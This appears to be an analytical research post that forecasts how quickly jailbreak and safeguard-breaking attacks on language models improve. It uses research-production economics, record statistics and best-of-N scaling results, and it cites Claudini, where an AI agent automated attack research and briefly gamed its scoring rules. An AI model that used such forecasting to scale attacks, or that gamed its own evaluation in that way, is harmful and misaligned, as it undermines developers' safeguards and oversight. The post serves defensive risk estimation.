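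| Mixed-integer programming, 21 years | *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 2-fold every 13 months | 13 months |
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Ho and colleagues | 44-fold in total | 15 months |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 50-fold in total | 3.5 years |
| Median textbook algorithm, a million items | Sherry and Thompson | 15% a year | 5 years |
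| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | Koch and colleagues | 9-fold in total | 6.3 years |
| Satisfiability competitions, 2007–2011 | Grace | 5–15% a year | 5–14 years |

### Which fields resemble attack research?

The fastest rate in the table is about twenty times the slowest, so a forecast depends heavily on which fields it uses as a reference class.

Research on attacks against language models is only a few years old, while satisfiability solvers and textbook algorithms had decades of work behind them when these studies measured them. Young fields still have easy improvements to find, which is one reason to favour the rates near the top of the table.

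The staff of the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year while language models were improving quickly. Attack research has also grown from almost nothing, but nobody has published a count of the people or computing involved, and malicious users don't report theirs. If most past progress in attacks came from a rapid increase in effort, progress will slow when effort grows more slowly, unless AI agents take over the research.

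Attack research, like industrial planning, has a clear score. Such fields tend to improve quickly, but Grace warns that what is easy to measure may improve faster than what people care about. For attacks, the cost of getting a forbidden answer may fall much faster than the cost of getting a correct and usable one.

The largest difference is that a safeguard's operator can respond to attacks by retraining a classifier or closing an account, whereas a planning problem stays the same after somebody solves it. The rates in the table can therefore inform a forecast for a safeguard that stays fixed, but not for one that its operator keeps updating. Chess is closer to an updated safeguard, because a program's rating depends on opponents that are also improving.

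Textbook algorithms are probably the weakest comparison. Sherry and Thompson counted only exact methods, which guarantee a correct answer, and some of those can't improve because mathematicians have proved them optimal. An attack doesn't need a guarantee and can succeed by luck.

The closest matches seem to be language models, because the field is young and research effort is growing, and mixed-integer solvers, because they have a clear score. Judging by these two fields, the cost to break a frozen safeguard might halve every eight months to three and a half years at the human pace of research, with one year as a convenient middle value. This range is a judgement by analogy, since nobody has measured it for attacks. Many textbook problems have seen no progress, so some safeguards may also hardly become cheaper to break.

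### The research production law

Agents change the amount of research, so a forecast needs a link between effort and progress. Economists often use a law that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the quality of the methods, for example how many safeguards an attacker can break per unit of computing, and *R* is research effort. The constant *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort helps at a given moment. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas become harder to find as methods improve.

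In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three other economists used this law to compare progress with research effort in several industries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence as showing that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research.

Suppose the cost to break a safeguard currently halves each year, and agents suddenly multiply research effort by ten. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes about 3.2 times faster (10^0.5), and the halving time drops from twelve months to just under four.

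The boost then wears off. If β is also 0.5 and effort stays at its new level, the halving time rises to eight months after one year and is back to twelve months after two. By then attack methods are ten times as good as at the start, so a safeguard that cost $1,000 to break costs about $100. Without the agents, and with effort constant at its old level, it would have cost about $350.

How long the boost lasts depends on the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research. Progress falls back to its original speed once methods have improved by a factor of 10^(λ/β), which is 10 in this example but only 3.2 if the ratio is 0.5. A single jump in effort therefore gives attackers a limited head start. For progress to stay faster permanently, effort must keep growing, and the lasting growth rate of *A* is then λ/β times the growth rate of effort.

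Research effort could well keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the effort of attack agents grew at that rate and the returns to research were 1, attack methods would eventually also improve 3.3-fold a year, a halving time of seven months. This is only an illustration, but it shows that growth in computing could matter more than the initial switch from people to agents.

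The value of λ is uncertain. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates, most of them between 0.1 and 0.5, with one range that reaches 0.85. Across this span, ten times the effort would make progress 1.3 to 7 times as fast. These estimates describe human researchers in whole economies, and many use patents to measure success. Agents could duplicate more work than people do, since copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. In *Claudini*, even two different models arrived at the same central idea. But agents can share every result immediately, which competing laboratories rarely do.

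Better statistics may not settle the matter. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that researchers often don't know which effort to count. For chess programs, they could count only the few people who write the leading ones or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrower count usually grows much faster, which makes the returns look smaller. Often no measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. The data frequently can't distinguish a λ of 0.5 from a λ of zero, though Erdil and colleagues don't conclude that research is useless.

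For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues estimate returns of about 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the effort spent improving it both roughly tripled each year. They also cite other measurements of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for the whole development process. If effort tripled each year in those cases too, returns would be between 0.4 and 2.1.

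### How much effort do agents add?

Most of the evidence from 2026 consists of people's own estimates. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. There is good reason for caution, because a 2025 experiment found that AI tools made software engineers less productive. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

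Workers' productivity is also only part of the research effort in the production law, because experiments need computers too. Suppose labour makes up a third of the inputs to research, roughly the share of salaries in one estimate of the cost of developing AI models. If each input counts in proportion to its cost, as economists usually assume, making workers four times as productive multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. With λ at 0.5, research would then speed up by only about 1.3 times.

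Attack research may respond more strongly to extra effort. If experiments need so few resources that labour is nearly the only input, the same fourfold gain doubles the speed of research. If agents run the whole research loop, effort no longer depends on the number of people, and a hundredfold increase in effort would make research ten times faster at first. These illustrative speed-ups range from 1.3 to 10 times, and no published experiment has measured where attack research falls in that range. The contests between Anvil and human experts didn't test how quickly either side could improve its methods, so they don't answer this question.

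The nature of the task supports a higher figure. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and the result of an attack on a classifier is easy to check.

Even so, Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why AI could produce only a temporary spurt of progress. A method may be close to its natural limit, as when a program already uses half of a chip's capacity and can at most double its speed. Progress may also stall because agents improve only part of the process. Suppose an attack costs $900 in computing and $100 in accounts that the operator will close. If agents make the computing ten times cheaper, the total falls from $1,000 to $190. However much cheaper the computing gets, the total can't fall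 below $100.

Agents may also face diminishing returns, quickly finding the improvements within their reach and little after that. The production law would represent this as a high β. *Claudini*'s agents depended on published attacks, which is consistent with this possibility. In that case, a new human idea could start another burst of progress, because agents would soon combine it with what was already known.

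The agents are also improving. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate without any additional people or chips if each point models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by more than 15%. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above a model from February 2025, so even the optimistic fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

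The researchers therefore doubt that AI progress yet sustains its own acceleration, but they think the effect is growing. Attack research can benefit without improving AI models itself, because if general research produces better agents, the effective effort in attack research rises even when the number of agents stays the same.

### Computing as a bottleneck

Ten times as many agents can't run ten times as many experiments if the computers are already fully used. This limit could be serious in AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. It is still unclear whether clever researchers can make up for scarce computing, since the one study Cunningham and colleagues cite on the question was inconclusive.

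*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that computing power may limit progress in algorithms. Researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but be unable to explore most of them until hardware improves. This would explain why algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates in several fields. It would also mean that an attacker with many chips and ordinary agents could make faster progress than one with better agents and few chips.

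Computing power hardly limits research on attacks against small open models. In *Claudini*'s experiment on the safeguard model, each test during the research took about two seconds on a modern processor. A hundred such tests take a few minutes, so the agent probably spends longer thinking and programming than testing. More agents could speed up this research considerably, at least until they begin to duplicate one another's work.

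An attacker testing methods against a closed model is likely to run out of requests before running out of computing power. If each test took 2,800 messages, as Anvil's hardest cybersecurity tasks did, an agent would send 280,000 messages to try 100 new methods. With a limit of 100 suspicious requests per account, the research could use up as many as 2,800 accounts before the attacker had a finished method. The attacker could practise on an open model instead, but the results might not carry over to the closed one.

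Small experiments can also lead researchers to the wrong methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation may look modest, or even harmful, at a small scale and prove valuable only at a large one. An autoresearch loop that gives each attack two seconds of computing would discard any method that needs an hour to show its advantage. Finding such methods requires more compute for every test, including the many that fail, so well-funded attackers have an advantage that more agents alone can't provide.

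## When will the next stronger attack arrive, and how much stronger will it be?

A halving time describes average progress over years, but developers experience progress as single events. Someone finds an attack that beats every earlier one, which statisticians call a record, and then nothing better may appear for months. The statistical theory of records gives the chance that the record will be broken within a given number of further tries, and it relates the size of the gain to the distribution of scores. The simplest version of the theory fits almost no real series of records, but the mismatches help identify what else drives progress.

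### Independent tries

Suppose researchers test attacks one after another and score each one. Suppose also that the scores are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, with no ties. The *n*th attack sets a record if its score is the best so far. Each of the first *n* attacks is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the *n*th sets a record is 1/*n*. The first attack always sets a record, the second has a 50% chance, and the hundredth has a 1% chance.

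The average number of records in 100 tries is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. For a large number of tries *n*, the sum is close to ln *n* + 0.58 (Krug, *Records in a changing world*), so a thousand tries give about 7.5 records on average and a million about 14.4. The actual count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.9 for 100 tries, so three or seven records would be unremarkable.

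The same argument gives the chance that today's record will be beaten. Suppose researchers have made *n* tries and continue until the total is *k* times as large. The best of all *kn* tries is equally likely to be any of them, and (*k* − 1)*n* of them are new, so the chance of a new record is (*k* − 1)/*k*. Doubling the total gives a 50% chance, and a tenfold increase gives 90%. If people have attacked a safeguard at a steady pace for two years and continue at that pace, their best attack has a 50% chance of remaining the best for two more years.

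These results hold for any continuous distribution of scores, because only the ranking matters. The median wait for the next record is about as long as all the work so far, but the average wait is infinite, because a few extremely long waits dominate it. In this model, a new best attack yesterday doesn't change the chance of another today.

### More tries and better tries

AI agents could change the number of attempts per period, their quality, or both. The statistician Yang modeled a growing number of attempts to find out whether population growth could explain why Olympic records are broken so often. In Yang's model, which Krug describes, the chance of a record in any period is the number of attempts in that period divided by the total so far. If the number per period grows by a factor *a* each time, this chance settles at 1 − 1/*a*. Yang estimated that the population grew by about 8% between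 Games, which gives a chance of 7.4%, or one record every 13 or 14 Games. Olympic records were broken much more often than that, so Yang concluded that population growth couldn't be the main reason.

For attacks, the growth could be far larger than 8%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have made 1,000 tries at a rate of 200 a year, and that agents then start making 2,000 a year. The chance of a record in the first year with agents is 2,000/3,000, or 67%, compared with 17% if people had continued alone. It drops to 40% in the second year and 29% in the third, because the agents also have to beat their own earlier results. A one-off jump in tries raises the chance of a record only temporarily, just as a one-off jump in effort sped up progress only temporarily in the research production law. To keep the chance high, the number of tries must keep growing. If it grew 3.3-fold a year,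 the estimated growth of the world's AI computing capacity, the yearly chance of a record would stay at about 70%.

Ballerini and Resnick modelled the second case, in which the tries themselves get better. In their linear drift model, the score of try *n* is a random number plus *c* × *n*, so the typical score rises by *c* each time and the chance of a record no longer falls towards zero. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) gives an exact formula for random numbers that follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. The chance of a record at each try approaches 1 − *e*^(−*c*), where *c* is measured against the scale of the random variation. If *c* is 0.1, the hundredth try has a 9.5% chance of being a record, compared with 1% without drift, and 100 tries give about 12 records on average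 instead of 5.2.

For the Gumbel distribution, this formula becomes Yang's if *a* equals *e*^*c*. Improving every attempt by a fixed amount then has the same effect on the timing of records as multiplying the number of attempts. Forecasters therefore can't tell from the dates of successful attacks alone whether attackers are making more attempts or better ones.

How much a given improvement matters also depends on the spread of scores. Franke and colleagues found that drift has less effect when the distribution is broad. If exceptional results are common enough, a small rise in the typical score hardly changes when the next record appears. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables with a linear trend*, found that with drift, one record can make the next more or less likely, depending on the shape of the distribution. Two stronger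 attacks in quick succession are therefore not a reliable sign that a third will soon follow.

Krug shows that more varied tries also produce extra records, even if they are no better on average. This could put agents at a disadvantage. In Anthropic's comparison, Anvil carried out most strategies better than people did but used fewer kinds of attack. A million tries from a narrow range may produce fewer records than expected for that number.

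### The size of the gain

The chance of a record depends only on rankings, but the record's size depends on how the best scores are distributed. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) sorts distributions into three classes by their upper tail, which describes how quickly high scores become rare. The table shows average results for one example from each class, starting from a record of 80.

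| Upper tail | Rule for the next record | Next three records |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at 100, all scores equally likely | Half of the remaining gap disappears | 90, 95, 97.5 |
| Exponential, with a mean gain of 5 | The gain stays the same | 85, 90, 95 |
| Heavy (a power law with exponent 5) | The record grows by 25% | 100, 125, 156 |

The exponential case follows from the distribution's lack of memory. When a score beats the current record, the margin has the same distribution whatever the record is, so each new record adds the same amount on average. With a heavy tail, the average margin is proportional to the record, so the gains grow as the record rises.

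Which of these classes attacks belong to depends on the measure. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so its gains must eventually shrink. The cost of the same attacks may fall by a similar factor with each new record, which gives steps of similar size on a logarithmic scale. Changing the scale doesn't change the dates of the records, but it can turn shrinking gains into steady ones.

Equal average steps in the logarithm of cost also imply a halving time if tries grow exponentially. Suppose that each record lowers the natural logarithm of the cost to break by 0.5 on average, which typically cuts the cost by about 40%. Ten times as many tries then bring about 2.3 more records and divide the cost by about 3.2. If tries grow 3.3-fold a year, the cost halves about every 14 months. This calculation is illustrative, since nobody has measured the tail for attacks on language models, but the result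 lies within the range of eight months to three and a half years suggested by other fields. Steady progress can therefore come from an unchanging stock of possible attacks as long as the search keeps growing exponentially, but progress slows once that growth stops.

### Speedruns, benchmarks and other records

Forecasting from records works to some extent in practice. Speedrunners, who try to finish a computer game as fast as possible, keep careful lists of record times. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected 1,731 world records from 25 kinds of speedrun and 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks.

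These data clearly contradict the model of independent tries at a constant pace, in which the wait between records grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time. After ten more records, the wait would be about 22,000 times as long, but the real gaps stayed the same or grew slowly.

A model in which the number of tries grows exponentially would fit better. Erdil and Sevilla object that a forecaster who is free to choose both the growth in tries and the shape of the distribution can fit any series of records, so a good fit explains little. The same objection applies to models of attacks unless someone counts the tries.

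They instead looked for a pattern in the sizes of the gains and found a power law, in which the average gain from improvement number *t* is proportional to *t* raised to a negative exponent. For speedruns the exponent was about −0.93, so the tenth improvement was typically about 12% as large as the first in relative terms. For benchmarks it was about −0.57, which puts the tenth improvement at about 27% of the first. They measured benchmark gains in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones, because an error rate can't fall below zero. The benchmark series were too short to show that a power law fits better than other patterns of shrinking gains.

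To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size. The average error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement. This comparison favors the model because an improvement had occurred in every case. In a fairer test, they predicted speedrun records eight weeks ahead without knowing whether the records would be broken. The model's error was only slightly lower than that of a no-change forecast, at 3.17% compared with 3.99%.

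Most of the error in Erdil and Sevilla's predictions of the size of speedrun gains came from a few large jumps, which every method they tried had trouble predicting. Their model puts 95% of gains at a given point in a series within a range whose top is about 54 times its bottom. About one improvement in 50 is ten times as large as recent ones. These rare jumps may matter more than the typical gain to a developer with one safeguard to protect.

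Some speedruns also switched from slow to fast progress. The model cannot predict these switches, and too few occurred to study. The arrival of AI agents in attack research could cause a similar switch, in which case earlier gains would not reliably predict later ones.

Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *On the Records*, studied a wider range of records, with 171 series and 5,278 records from sports, games, technology and biology. They wrote the study in three days as an experiment, so its comparisons are rough. Sports improved least with each new record, followed by games, bacteria evolving in a laboratory, and technology. Some technologies, such as supercomputers and gene sequencing, improved steadily. The heights of the tallest buildings and the weights of the largest pumpkins rose little for a long time and then rose quickly.

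A model of independent attempts at a constant rate matched almost none of these series. Yang's model, which assumes a growing population, matched the timing better, and Berdahl and colleagues couldn't rule out its predicted pattern of waits for about two-thirds of the series. But the growth rates needed to fit the waits were at most 0.8%, so the researchers suspect that other causes matter too.

One of those causes is that the same people keep setting records. Four athletes set 48 of the 55 records in the women's pole vault. Their attempts aren't independent draws from a population, because an athlete who has just set a record is unusually likely to set another. In attack research, a single capable agent, or a laboratory with a good automated system, could likewise produce a run of records that ends when it has used up its best ideas.

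### Two records that fell in 2026

RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can split a large number into its two prime factors. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers, whose sizes are given in bits. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). AI agents and graphics processors helped, according to a news item on a Czech technology site (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). Stephen Weis reports factoring an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September (*RSA-896*, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) counts two records in 16 days. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) also lists an 895-bit number as factored that year, which would add a third record if it came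 before the 896-bit one.

A model of steady, independent tries can't easily explain a second record sixteen days after the first. Those days add only about 0.7% to the work since 2020, so under that model the second record had a chance of at most 0.7%. But a factoring record falls when somebody organises enough computing, rather than by luck, and anyone who knows the best method can estimate how much a number needs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software for graphics processors, and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 processor-years, equivalent to about 1,100 processors running at once.

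By the standard formula for the method's running time, each of the two September records required about 2.6 times as much computing as the previous one. Together they raised the computing required to 6.7 times that of the 2020 record, which amounts to a doubling every 2.4 years. A forecaster who looked only at September would see difficulty rise 2.6-fold in 16 days, whereas the whole period shows modest progress that all came at the end. *Is RSA broken?* describes the new results as faster engineering rather than a mathematical breakthrough, so the agents probably caught up on improvements that people could have made earlier. The next gain may again have to wait for better hardware or a new idea. By the website's estimate, a 2048-bit number, the common standard today, is still about 35 billion times harder than the 896-bit one.

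Progress can also leave a series of records unchanged. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. This didn't require factoring a larger number, so the record for the largest number factored didn't change. Similarly, a list of the highest success rates against AI safeguards wouldn't show a fall in the cost of attacks.

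The other series ended in 2026. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers) with the method taught in school takes about *n*^3 arithmetic operations. Decades of work lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the limit to be 2. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October, and an AI system's proof that no method can have a lower exponent in November.

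The exponent could fall by only 0.12 more, not the 0.37 that researchers who expected a limit of 2 believed possible. A single result took it all the way to the limit, so no further record is possible. In the simple model with a ceiling, by contrast, random tries approach the limit in smaller and smaller steps but never reach it.

Attacks can reach a limit. *Claudini*'s best program succeeded in every test against one hardened model, so no later attack can have a higher success rate on those tests, though it could still use fewer resources. For most safeguards, nobody has proved where the limit is. A long run of small gains could mean that attackers are close to it, or that they haven't yet found the right method.

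### An agent's record count

*Claudini* numbers the versions of the attack program that an AI agent wrote, so the agent's progress can be compared with the theory. In the experiment with random text, the agent ran 100 tests, and a lower loss was better. *Claudini* lists nine versions that set a new best loss on the practice targets: 3, 13, 15, 50, 53, 56, 60, 79 and 82. Version 1 is also a record by definition, and version 6 seems to be one too, since the study describes it as a strong early improvement. There were therefore nine records, or eleven with these two included, compared with the 5.2 expected from independent tries.

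Independent tries would produce nine or more records about 5% of the time, and eleven or more about 0.6% of the time. The timing of the records is stronger evidence that the tries were not independent. The agent set five records in the second half of the run, where independent tries would set 0.7 on average and five or more only about 0.06% of the time. The agent's later tries were clearly better than its earlier ones, as in the drift model, because it kept building on its best programs.

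People also influenced this run by switching the model under attack twice. The losses in this comparison all refer to the first model, so the switches didn't create records by changing the scale. But they may have led the agent to try methods it wouldn't otherwise have tried, and without them the run might have produced fewer records. The count therefore reflects both the agent's work and its supervisors' decisions.

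A developer who sees no stronger attack for a while has little reason to conclude that attackers have reached a limit. After version 15, the agent went 34 tests without a record and then set four in eleven tests. According to the theory, even independent tries would produce a gap that long after version 15 about 31% of the time.

After version 15, the agent kept improving on its practice targets, but most of the improvement didn't carry over to other models. Between versions 15 and 82, the loss on the practice targets fell from 0.54 to 0.12, while the loss on new targets, averaged over five models, fell only from 1.88 to 1.85. Of the six versions that set records on the practice targets from test 50 onwards, four had a higher average loss on the new targets than version 15.

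A naive count would have been even more misleading in the first run against the safeguard model. The best legitimate loss on the practice request was about 1.19. After the agent began to exploit the scoring rules, the reported loss fell to 0.03, which looks like the largest breakthrough of the run.

### Missing failures

*Claudini* is unusual because it numbers the agent's versions, so an outsider can estimate how many tries each record took. Most publications on attacks describe only the attack that worked. The number of tries can't be inferred from the attack itself, and without it the formula 1 − 1/*k* is of little use. If the best published attack came from 100 tries, another 100 would have an even chance of beating it, but if it came from 10,000, another 100 would have a chance of only 1%.

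Records also don't show changes in the results just below them. Berdahl and colleagues give the example of the New York City Marathon, where the course record fell by 15% in the first five years and by only another 5% over the next 40, even though the times of the top 100 runners changed considerably during those 40 years. For safeguards, the equivalent would be a growing number of attacks that almost work, which an operator may be able to see in its logs before any succeeds.

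Small tests also make it harder to tell when an attack sets a record. An attack tested on 40 requests has only 41 possible success rates, so a slightly better attack often ties with the record instead of beating it. Random variation in the test can make a slightly worse attack look like a record. The theory assumes exact scores without ties, and few published attack results come close to meeting that assumption.

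Public records include only the attacks that people disclose. Criminals have good reason to keep a working attack secret, and developers often withhold details until they have fixed the weakness. The best existing attack is therefore at least as strong as the best published one. A forecast based on public records predicts when a stronger attack will become public, which may be well after someone first uses it.

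## How does a stronger or longer attack change the success rate?

A record shows that the best attack has improved, but a developer also needs to know how many more targets attackers will break. A stronger attack can break more targets because each try is more likely to work, and a longer attack can break more because it makes more tries. In either case, forecasters can't extend the success rate in a straight line.

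The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Each tenfold increase in attempts added about 29 percentage points. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because it would give 92% for a thousand attempts and 121% for ten thousand.

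Forecasters therefore convert the percentage into a measure with no ceiling, such as the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 1 at a success rate of 50%, 4 at 80% and 99 at 99%, and their logarithm can take any value. For repeated tries, the failure rate is often more convenient. When the success rate rises from 90% to 99%, only a tenth as many attacks fail. Forecasters can also use the cost per success.

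### Repeated tries

If every try succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With Opus 4.5's single-try rate of 4.7%, this formula gives 38% for ten tries, close to the measured 33.6%, but 99% for a hundred tries, far above the measured 63%.

The formula overestimates the success rate because some targets break after a few tries and others take many, so the later tries go mostly to the hard ones. The table illustrates the size of this effect with invented numbers. In all three cases, the average chance of success on the first try is 20%.

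| Targets | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All break on 20% of tries | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| Half break on 40% of tries, half never break | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Chances follow a beta distribution with α = 0.3 | 20% | 53% | 76% |

The beta distribution is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). A low α means that many targets have a chance of breaking close to zero. If the chances follow this distribution, the average failure rate after *N* tries is

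Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*)] ≈ *C* × *N*^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, and *C* is a constant. The approximation on the right holds when *N* is large. After *N* tries, the surviving targets are mostly those whose chance of breaking on any one try is below about 1/*N*. When that chance is small, the share of targets below it is proportional to the chance raised to the power α, so the share of survivors is proportional to (1/*N*)^α.

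If α is 0.3, ten times as many tries multiply the failure rate by 10^(−0.3), which is almost exactly one half. A success rate of 20% would then rise to about 60%, because failures fall from 80% to 40%. The table gives 53% because it uses the exact formula, and the approximation is still rough after so few tries. From ten tries to a hundred, the failure rate falls from 47% to 24%, which is close to half. Raising the success rate from 60% to 95% means halving the failure rate three more times, which takes a thousand times as many tries.

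Under the same model, the chance that the next try works after *N* failures in a row is α/(α + β + *N*). In the table's example, this chance starts at 20% and drops to 2.6% after ten failures and 0.3% after a hundred. It drops because the failures are evidence that the target was hard from the start, not because the target has become stronger.

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent each of 60 harmful requests, unchanged, to three small models up to ten times. Phi-3 Mini complied with 43% of the requests within five tries and with only another 9% in the next five. For the other two models, the chance of success per try stayed roughly constant, but they complied with only about four and six requests, too few to show a trend.

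A beta distribution doesn't fit every case. If fitted to the attack success rates against Opus 4.5 for one and ten attempts, it predicts about 85% for a hundred. That is closer than 99% to the observed 63%, but still well above it. Gray Swan's tests evidently included more very hard targets than we would infer from the first ten attempts.

### Forecasts from small tests

Developers would like to run a hundred tries and predict the result of a thousand. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this with 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automatic judges (models that decide whether an answer is harmful). They estimated α from 100 tries per request and multiplied the failure rate at 100 tries by (100/1,000)^α to predict the rate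 at 1,000.

The beta model's predictions for 1,000 tries missed the measured success rate by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate as its true rate, missed by 12.04 points. It gives a request that failed all of its first 100 tries no chance of succeeding later. In one test of random spelling changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true success rate after 1,000 tries was 92.6%. The simpler method predicted 77.2%, and the beta model predicted 89.4%.

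Feng and colleagues also estimated how many tries an attack needs to reach 95% success. In three cases, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These forecasts are useful, but they extrapolate at most tenfold beyond the data and rely on the assumption that attackers can make as many independent tries as they like.

The exponent α can matter more than the success rate on the first try. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random spelling changes did worse than a trained attack model on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

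Models differ in the same way. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak and collected 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of them produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. If the share of requests with no harmful answer follows a power law, each tenfold increase in tries left about 72% of that share for Llama and 93% for Phi-4. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but less safe beyond about 1,000 answers per request.

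### The worst of many queries

An attacker can also send many different queries instead of repeating one, and the risk then depends heavily on the few most likely to work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a test of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how dangerous the worst query among tens of thousands would be.

They used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes record values. For each query, they measured the probability *p* that it produces the harmful output, converted *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and took the ten highest scores in the test. If the distribution of scores has a suitable tail, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they extended that line to larger numbers of queries.

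As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries typically works once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst query works about once in 460 tries and then about once in 60. If the developer had sampled each query only once, a test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answer.

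Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before safety training. Their forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

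When tests of 900 queries were used to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half of the time.

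The extreme-value forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Real attackers change queries that fail, and even small changes can greatly affect the success rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. One rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. An attacker who had repeated the original wording thousands of times would have learned almost nothing about how the model handled the request.

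A test can predict variation among queries if it includes that variation. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to estimate the distribution of probabilities, then used that distribution to accurately predict the worst cases in the other 70%. They also needed fewer samples for each estimate because they sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. For harmful answers that occur about once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples were enough. The method requires the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

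### When more tries work much faster

The power law depends on a supply of targets that are almost perfectly safe. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, an account from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describe what happens when a strong attack removes that supply. They found that failures then shrink roughly as

*C* × *k*^(−ν) × *e*^(−μ*k*)

where *k* is the number of tries, ν plays the role of α, and μ depends on the safest target. If some targets come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest target has some minimum chance of breaking on each try, μ is positive, and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

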